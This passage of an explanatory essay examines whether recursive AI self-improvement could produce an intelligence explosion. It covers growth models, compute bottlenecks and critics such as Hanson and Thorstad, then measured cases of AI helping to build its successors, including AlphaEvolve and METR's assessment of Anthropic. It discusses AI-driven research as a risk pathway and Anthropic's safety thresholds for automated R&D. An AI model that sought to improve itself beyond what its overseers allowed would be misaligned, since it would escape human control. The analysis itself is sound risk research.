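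The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10²⁴ operations, and guessed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the model's operations were as useful as the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much computing as a human to learn. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ to allow for improvements on the brain itself, since, for example, people spend only a small part of their lives studying and evolution produced the brain without foresight. This gives a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with 10¹² in the middle.

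The first part of this calculation measures how inefficient today's training is. If GPT-6 had needed a hundred times less computing than Forethought guessed, the room for better software would shrink by a factor of a hundred, but the best possible software would be just as good. Only the second part, the factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, compares the best possible software with people, and it has the least evidence behind it.

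Forethought describes the note as rough and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions. The note leaves out regulation and diminishing returns. Both could slow progress long before physical limits do, and so could research costs and the supply of chips.

More effective compute also doesn't translate directly into ability. Tic-tac-toe players would gain nothing from a factor of 10³². If a problem can only be solved by trying every combination, the same factor would allow 106 more yes-or-no choices. Tasks such as designing drugs or proving theorems probably lie somewhere between these two cases and tasks where performance has improved steadily with more compute, but nobody knows exactly where.

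### How high the ceiling is

The gap between human ability and perfect performance depends on the task. An ordinary adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and Tinsley came close in checkers. In Go, perfect play is even further above human play than KataGo is, since the ring attack shows that KataGo makes mistakes. Nobody can calculate the perfect result in science or engineering, but the physical limits on computing are so far above the brain that they are unlikely to stop progress near the human level. Other limits, such as a shortage of experimental data, might stop it there.

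Even if minds can be improved a great deal, a builder may not be able to find the best possible design. Suppose the design of a mind consists of 300 yes-or-no choices, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ designs, and the builder can only pick designs at random and test them. If it picks three million, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in the best millionth of all designs. But if the ultimate laptop tested one design per operation for the age of the universe, its chance of finding the single best one would be about one in 10²².

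A design can rank in the best millionth and still be much worse than the best one. If only one design works at all, as with a combination lock, every other design is useless whatever its rank. In practice, small changes to a design often cause only small changes in performance, so a builder can use the result of one test to decide where to look next and do far better than picking at random. AlphaZero improved in this way and became superhuman at Go after encountering a tiny fraction of the possible positions. But no person or program has established which opening move in Go is best.

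## Hanson's UberTool and whether self-improvement sustains itself

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a company could improve its tools by keeping them secret and using each one to make the next, much as AlphaZero later improved by playing only against itself. He was writing on a blog he shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and their argument became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

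Some tools help improve other tools. A more accurate lathe can make parts for a better drill, which can then make parts for a better lathe. Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually well. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and works on whatever makes its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

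Hanson had doubts because tools have always improved one another, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But these tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

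Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved the project. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A word processor with ten users will still have faults that a million users would have found in a week. UberTool's secrecy would cut it off from this help.

Engelbart's team is only one example, and it might have done better with more money. Still, Hanson had good reason to ask why anyone who finds UberTool's plan unreasonable should expect a small team of AI systems to succeed with the same plan.

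### Improving the designer

Yudkowsky answered that AI systems would have more "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't. The mouse made it easier to edit a document, but the people designing the next tool had the same brains as before. An AI that redesigns itself, as Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote in 2012, "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

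Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

Yudkowsky's distinction is real, but it doesn't show that improvement will continue. Suppose a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, makes every program it processes twice as fast. If you run the compiler on itself, it becomes twice as fast. Running it on itself again makes it no faster, because it has already applied all its techniques. To keep improving, a builder has to keep finding new techniques.

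In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report reprinted in the same book, Yudkowsky restated the issue as one of *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He compared this with the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, where each atom that splits can cause others to split. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one other on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. In the 1942 reactor the average was about 1.0006, enough to double the reaction every couple of minutes.

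Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are high comes from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to several times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years, with no obvious sign that further gains were getting much harder. But natural selection produced those brains, and it didn't get better at producing them as they improved. Human evolution is therefore some evidence that minds can improve a lot, but weak evidence about what happens when minds do the designing.

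*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number for AI research by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1. For example, if each improvement leads to another that is 0.6 times as large, the total effect of one human improvement is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or 2.5 times the original. This loop multiplies the effect of human work, but it stops if the human work stops.

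### Tools have always built tools

Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that machines designing machines would change less than people expect. An enormous collection of existing tools already designs and builds each new one, and human ingenuity is only one component. Engineers in almost every field already depend on software for calculations that no person could do. He takes an example from the technology writer Ramez Naam, that Intel uses its chips to design faster chips. Intel has improved itself in this way for decades, yet its growth slowed as it got larger.

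Faster chips didn't speed up the human thinking in Intel's loop. Suppose designing a chip takes six weeks of computing and four weeks of human thought. The design will take at least four weeks however fast the computers become. If AI does the thinking too, faster chips shorten all ten weeks. The long history of people using tools to build tools is therefore weak evidence about what happens once people are no longer needed.

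Vinding's better argument is that even if a million times as many agents were writing software, the need for more hardware and energy would soon limit progress. Producing these takes mines, factories and power stations, so he concludes that whether intelligence can explode comes down to whether the economy can. He accepts that the world economy's growth rate has risen sharply before, but recent trends make him sceptical that it will do so again.

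K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, also attributes improvement to a whole system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes AI research as a set of tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running tests and comparing results. Separate AI services could take over these tasks one at a time, and better services would help develop still better ones. Research could eventually run with very little human labour, without any single agent rewriting itself or wanting to do so.

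The self-improvement loop can be equally strong whether developers build one agent or many services. In Drexler's version, the builder is a research system rather than a mind, and it may produce a better set of services instead of a better mind. A common objection is that one agent with a plan may work better than many services that need coordinating, so developers will still have a reason to build the agent. *Tools want to become agents* made a similar case.

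### A model of doublings

A simple growth model shows when such a loop would sustain itself. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles whenever software capability doubles.

Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The time for each doubling then follows in three steps:

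1. To double capability once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. There are now twice as many AI researchers to do this work, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

If r is 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder work, and every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives:

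| r | First three doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16 and 22 months | 53 years | about 418,000 years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years | 40 years |
| 1.4 | 12, 10 and 8 months | 4.8 years | 5.6 years |

Forethought's central guess was that software could improve by a factor of about 10¹², or forty doublings. With r at 1.4, the fortieth doubling takes about four hours, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 67 months. No real process could double infinitely many times in that period, so the model has to break down before the 67 months are over.

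The model also includes only the number of AI researchers, not their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this a labour explosion and points out that AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. If that is a better use of their time, progress would be faster than the model predicts.

### Estimates of r

If progress is steady, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, so training an equally capable model takes a third as much computing as the year before. They assume that research effort, which includes researchers and computing, also roughly triples. This makes r about 1, which is at the boundary.

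A small error could move the estimate of r above or below 1. Other estimates of annual progress range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold when all software improvements are counted. With research effort tripling each year, these would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 2.1 it takes about 30 per cent less time.

Other estimates span a similar range. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used values from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of 1.2. All these estimates come from a period when the number of researchers and the amount of computing grew together. They may be too high for a future in which AI supplies more labour but the number of chips stays the same.

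### Experiments, data and chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a laboratory suddenly had far more researchers but no more chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

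How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is zero, research works like a recipe with fixed proportions, and extra cooks are useless without extra flour. When it is high, more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose labour and computing matter equally at the start, and only the number of researchers increases:

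| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the researchers | With a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, Vinding is right that a million times as many agents would make little difference. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their estimate was well above 1 in one model and about zero in another, which accounts for the need for experiments to grow with the largest AI models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

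Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many advances in AI software help large training runs much more than small ones. If this holds generally, AI researchers could design excellent algorithms that bring little benefit until someone builds more chips. But developers may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected more computing power every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they have.

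AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, but no further improvement can take it below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the remaining stage. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to an apple-picking robot, which may quickly pick all the apples it can reach and leave the higher ones to people.

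A shortage of good training data could slow some abilities more than others. An AI might get much better at writing efficient code, which a computer can test automatically, without getting much better at running a hospital. The self-improvement loop needs only the abilities useful for AI research, so it could speed up while other abilities lag, a possibility Chalmers had raised.

More capable AI can also earn more money, which pays for chips, power and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even when the software loop can't do so alone. They expect it to be slower because the money must first be spent on building factories and data centres. Local opposition can also hinder construction, and developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

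### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether AI's present contribution to research is enough. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many tests into one score. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Historically, it takes about 15 per cent more software efficiency to raise the score by one point.
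2. With r at 1, it takes about 15 per cent more research effort to get that efficiency.
3. So the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that gave programmers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, so the loop would need to be a little under twice as strong to sustain itself.

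Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, each point brings only 2 to 4 per cent, and the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong.

Other changes in the assumptions make it easier for the loop to sustain itself. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the required return falls from 15 per cent to about 7, so 9 per cent would be enough. The 9 per cent is also an average, and the return has probably been rising. If the first eight points brought 4 per cent each and the last eight brought 14, productivity would still have increased about fourfold, but the current return would be just short of the original 15 per cent requirement.

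The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks isn't overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion, is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. He still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong.

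One of his reasons is that AI does much worse on real research than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's records for the first seven months of 2026, its models could complete research tasks that would take a person around 15 minutes without help about 80 per cent of the time. From benchmark scores, Naam would have expected the same success rate on tasks that would take a person about four hours. He acknowledges that the benchmark tasks differ from the research tasks.

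This is good evidence that AI couldn't yet run a research programme alone, but it doesn't directly measure whether self-improvement sustains itself. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still make a researcher much faster, and even if an agent needs no help, each improvement may still be harder than the last.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given. One of his main arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

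The growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and its result depends on how much harder they get. In Bloom's example, research effort doubled about four times in roughly four decades, while chip density doubled about 20 times. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold of 1. On these figures, if chips had been designing and building their successors, each doubling would have come sooner than the last. Software may be different, and the gains in chip density also required ever more expensive factories, which people had to build. Even so, the chip industry is a poor example of diminishing returns steep enough to stop a self-improving system.

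Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting. A post from Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, describes what would follow if designing machines resembles chess. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then ten times as long, say 100 years instead of 10, brings only about 20 times as much intelligence, which is barely faster than linear growth.

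But whether progress is linear depends on the scale, as Chalmers conceded about his own argument. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither scale measures how much a better designer would speed up research, which determines whether self-improvement sustains itself.

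Thorstad's third argument is that a process can move only as fast as its slowest essential part. This may be his best point, because Whitfill and Wu's results can't settle whether computing is such a part. He is also right that his opponents can't assume the returns they need. But the evidence allows r to be above or below 1, so it supports doubt about an explosion more than confidence that one won't happen.

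### Tests that take fixed time

Some tests, such as a trial that follows patients for five years, take the same time however clever the person running them is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated how this affects a highly intelligent agent.

In his simulation, an agent chooses ideas from a pool and tests them one at a time. Its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Suppose 10 per cent of the ideas are good, and one agent has an intelligence of 0.9 and another 0.1. The first picks a good idea 91 per cent of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and the second 19 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), so the first is 4.8 times as fast. If only 1 per cent of the ideas are good, the first is 8.3 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast,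 because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

Even an agent that always picked the best idea needed about nine times the length of a single test to make every available improvement. It finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 units when each took 100.

The limit of nine comes from how Luuk defines intelligence. If the starting intelligence were 0.001, the limit would be 900. His agents also can't run several tests at once, learn more from each test or replace a slow test with a quick simulation, and a cleverer agent might do all three. But his more general point still holds. If an improvement needs a certain number of tests in sequence, nobody can make it in less time than those tests take.

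Luuk accepts that this protects us much less in purely digital work, where tests can be very quick. AI research is mostly digital, but training a large model can take months. An AI could test a new prompt in seconds and a new training method in weeks, but testing a new way of making chips might take decades.

### A limit on speed and a limit on level

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time it takes to complete the loop once the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, a system can complete only finitely many generations by any given date. Each generation brings a finite improvement, so capability stays finite, however large the improvements are. Infinite growth in a finite time would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time.

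A minimum generation time can make little difference. Suppose each generation doubles software capability, r is 1.4, and no generation can take less than a month. The first 13 doublings still get progressively faster, and after that they come once a month. The system then reaches 40 doublings in about 89 months, instead of 67 without the minimum. It can no longer improve infinitely, but it still improves by a factor of 10¹² in less than seven and a half years.

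A limit on the final level can leave a faster-improving system behind a slower one. Suppose software can't improve beyond five doublings, or 32-fold, because every successor inherits a flaw in the original design. With r at 1.4, the system reaches this limit in three and a half years and stops. Another system with r at 0.7 but no such flaw takes longer with each doubling, yet it overtakes the first after about 14 years.

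The claim about optimal minds depends on where improvement stops, though most of the debate since UberTool has been about speed. Improvement could stop at several levels. Physics limits what any computer can do, but the best silicon chip may fall far short of that limit, and the best neural network may fall far short of what another kind of program could achieve on the same chip. The training data may leave out what a successor needs to know. Limitations in the first AI may stop progress even earlier, so two self-improving systems with the same chips and data could end up at different levels.

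## AI systems that helped build their successors, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, AI developers have measured what their systems contribute to later ones. Some measurements cover a single component, such as a piece of training code that runs faster, and others the rate at which a whole laboratory produces better models. A component is much easier to measure, because engineers can time the old and new versions side by side, but a faster component may make very little difference to the successor.

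### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved a component used in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator that can run and score any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
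2. Gemini models read the prompt and propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The database keeps versions that score well, along with some that are unlike the others, for later prompts.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a *kernel*, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices too large for the chip's fastest memory, so it cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, and Google's engineers had already written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on half of the matrix shapes collected from real use. The researchers kept the other half for testing.

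AlphaEvolve's rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so the two figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for roughly 5 per cent of training time. In that case, even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

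Gemini therefore helped to train later versions of Gemini by making part of the process faster without changing its result. The saving makes a successor more capable only if Google uses it for more training. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues used, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15 per cent more software efficiency, so a 1 per cent saving is worth less than a tenth of a point. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. They also report that work on such kernels used to take engineers months and now takes days of automated experiments. That could matter more than the 1 per cent saving if engineers have many other kernels to improve.

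### A machine-made learning rule

A second component is the rule by which an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Researchers have usually invented the rule for making these adjustments. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature*, had a neural network supply it instead. They call this network the meta-network, but it is easier to think of it as a teacher:

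1. A population of agents plays many different games. Besides choosing actions, each agent outputs some extra predictions, which have no fixed meaning at the start.
2. The teacher reads an agent's recent outputs and rewards, and gives it a target for each output.
3. The agent adjusts its own network to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. After several adjustments, the training procedure works out how changing the teacher would have led the agents to earn more reward, and changes it in that direction.

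The researchers then stopped updating the teacher and used it to train new agents. With Disco57, a teacher developed on 57 Atari video games, new agents reached a summary score of 13.86 on those games, where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. According to the paper, this beat every earlier learning rule, including the one in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero.

Disco57 also beat MuZero on 16 games from another collection, ProcGen. This result is more informative than the Atari one, because Disco57 was developed on the Atari games but not on ProcGen. It is good evidence that an automated search can find a better learning rule than experts have written, at least for video games.

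The choice of games limited what the search could find. When the researchers developed a teacher on 57 simple grid worlds, its agents did much worse on Atari. A teacher developed on 103 more varied environments did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on several other tasks, so Disco57 was only the best teacher found using one set of games.

People also decided what the teacher could see, what kind of targets it could set and how to train it. The agents it trained did not design a better teacher, so this was one step of improvement rather than a loop.

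### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives its models a task that looks closer to designing a successor. The model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's best model of May 2025 made the code about 3 times as fast, and its best model of April 2026 about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

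This is a large improvement in under a year, but the 52-fold speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Anthropic's engineers have spent years tuning the code for its large training runs, so an AI has much less waste to remove there. AlphaEvolve's kernel, where the gain was 23 per cent, is a better guide to what happens with code that experts have already tuned.

Anthropic also publishes figures for its research as a whole. It says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The second figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

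Both figures measure shares of the work, which can grow a great deal with little effect on the results. If an AI writes ten thousand extra lines of routine tests, its share of the code rises whether or not the next model is any better. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first ones, but developers usually hand over the easiest tasks first.

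### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by outsiders to measure a whole laboratory's models and find out whether AI help produces better ones sooner. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November.

Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, measures of how efficient its training had become, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

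METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. An index like this places models and tests on a single scale. In Epoch's version, the share of a test that a model should get right is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model should get half the test right. Researchers choose the values that best fit all the results at once. This lets them compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link the tests by taking both.

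Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR describes this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year.

#### How firm the 1.9 is

The confidence interval covers only chance variation within one method of calculation. Lorica reports that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

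Including unreleased models also affects the acceleration figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's technical document for a model called Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Leaving them out would ignore the period when AI probably helped most, but a trend that depends on a few recent models can change considerably when the next one arrives.

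The comparison also depends on the earlier rate, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 12 points a year rather than the 10 in the example, 19 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast.

METR's figure also depends on the choice of scale, a problem Chalmers conceded for his own argument. Suppose a company's models score 100, then 110 a year later, then 129 a year after that. Measured in points, the second year's gain is 1.9 times the first. If usefulness doubles with every 10 points, the second year adds 5.5 times as much usefulness as the first. METR's figure therefore has a fairly narrow meaning, because it is measured in points on an index built from well-specified tasks.

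These caveats make "twice as fast" a rough description, but they don't make the acceleration illusory. All the estimates are above 1, and Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data.

#### How much of it is due to AI

The models could be improving faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training is not the explanation. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, along with its warning about how uncertain that figure is. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

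The 80 per cent refers to the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounted for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have risen to about 1.2, and AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

With training compute ruled out, the explanation could still be a larger staff, more compute for experiments, or a good idea that a person had. A single idea can speed up a whole field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models first appeared in late 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes some of their effect. But Anthropic may have since had other ideas that outsiders don't know about.

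In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, researchers could compare the results with those of a version in which the builder never improved. No one can make the same comparison for Anthropic, so METR has to infer from indirect evidence what would have happened without Claude.

Part of that evidence comes from informal polls of employees. Those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for a model called Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and because a more productive employee doesn't make the company faster by the same amount. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes them only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

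METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had sped up labour at the company by about 1.55 times, whereas a staff survey had suggested 4 times. The surveys are more useful as a sign of direction, since staff seem to find each new model more helpful than the last, which fits an effect that grows over time.

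### The twofold threshold

Anthropic uses a twofold "dramatic acceleration" as a threshold for the risks of automated research. In its August 2026 public risk report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

The apparent disagreement with METR depends partly on what the two are counting. METR's central estimate is that the total pace has about doubled and that AI caused most of the increase. If AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7, its effect is still below the threshold. If the total pace has instead tripled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone multiplied the pace by 2.6, which is well above the threshold. If the total pace has risen to only 1.3 times what it was, the same 80 per cent gives AI a multiplier of just 1.24. METR's evidence is consistent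 with all three cases.

Anthropic was also less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of the August document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

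In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public document understated the acceleration.

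METR has the stronger argument about disclosure. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably not guess that the estimate was close to 2, with a good chance that the true value was above it. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, because reasonable methods disagree by much more than that.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy.

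### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.

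His reason is serious. A detailed account of which methods work would help competitors, and faster progress everywhere would increase the risks. But the same details would show how AI contributed. The published figures are consistent with Claude mostly fixing bugs and running experiments, which would make it a very good assistant, or with Claude finding new training methods, which would make it much closer to being the builder.

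Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, since the conclusions rest partly on what Anthropic removed. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it.

METR saw no evidence that shortages of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is especially hard to check because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. METR changed its view several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the result. If METR is right, the shortage of computing power for experiments that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure is not yet stopping Anthropic's progress. But the finding covers only 12 months, which is less time than it takes to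 build a chip factory.

### AI systems working alone

In METR's report, employees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to CNA, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model.

In a small experiment published in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work alone on two research questions. The questions came from papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the questions.

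Here "better" means good enough to satisfy an expert who has worked on the same question. That standard is much harder to define than the speed of a kernel, and the agents could not check their work against it. They had to judge for themselves whether an experiment answered the question, whereas AlphaEvolve had an evaluator that would have shown at once that a change was useless.

Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges when someone else takes a different approach to their own problem. The models were also older than the ones Anthropic's staff were using by October. The study is therefore weak evidence about what the newest systems can do, but it fits METR's finding that people still have to supply part of the work. If people choose the questions and recognise the good answers, then the builder is the whole laboratory, including its staff, and we can't infer from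 its speed what the AI could design by itself.

#### OpenAI's scale

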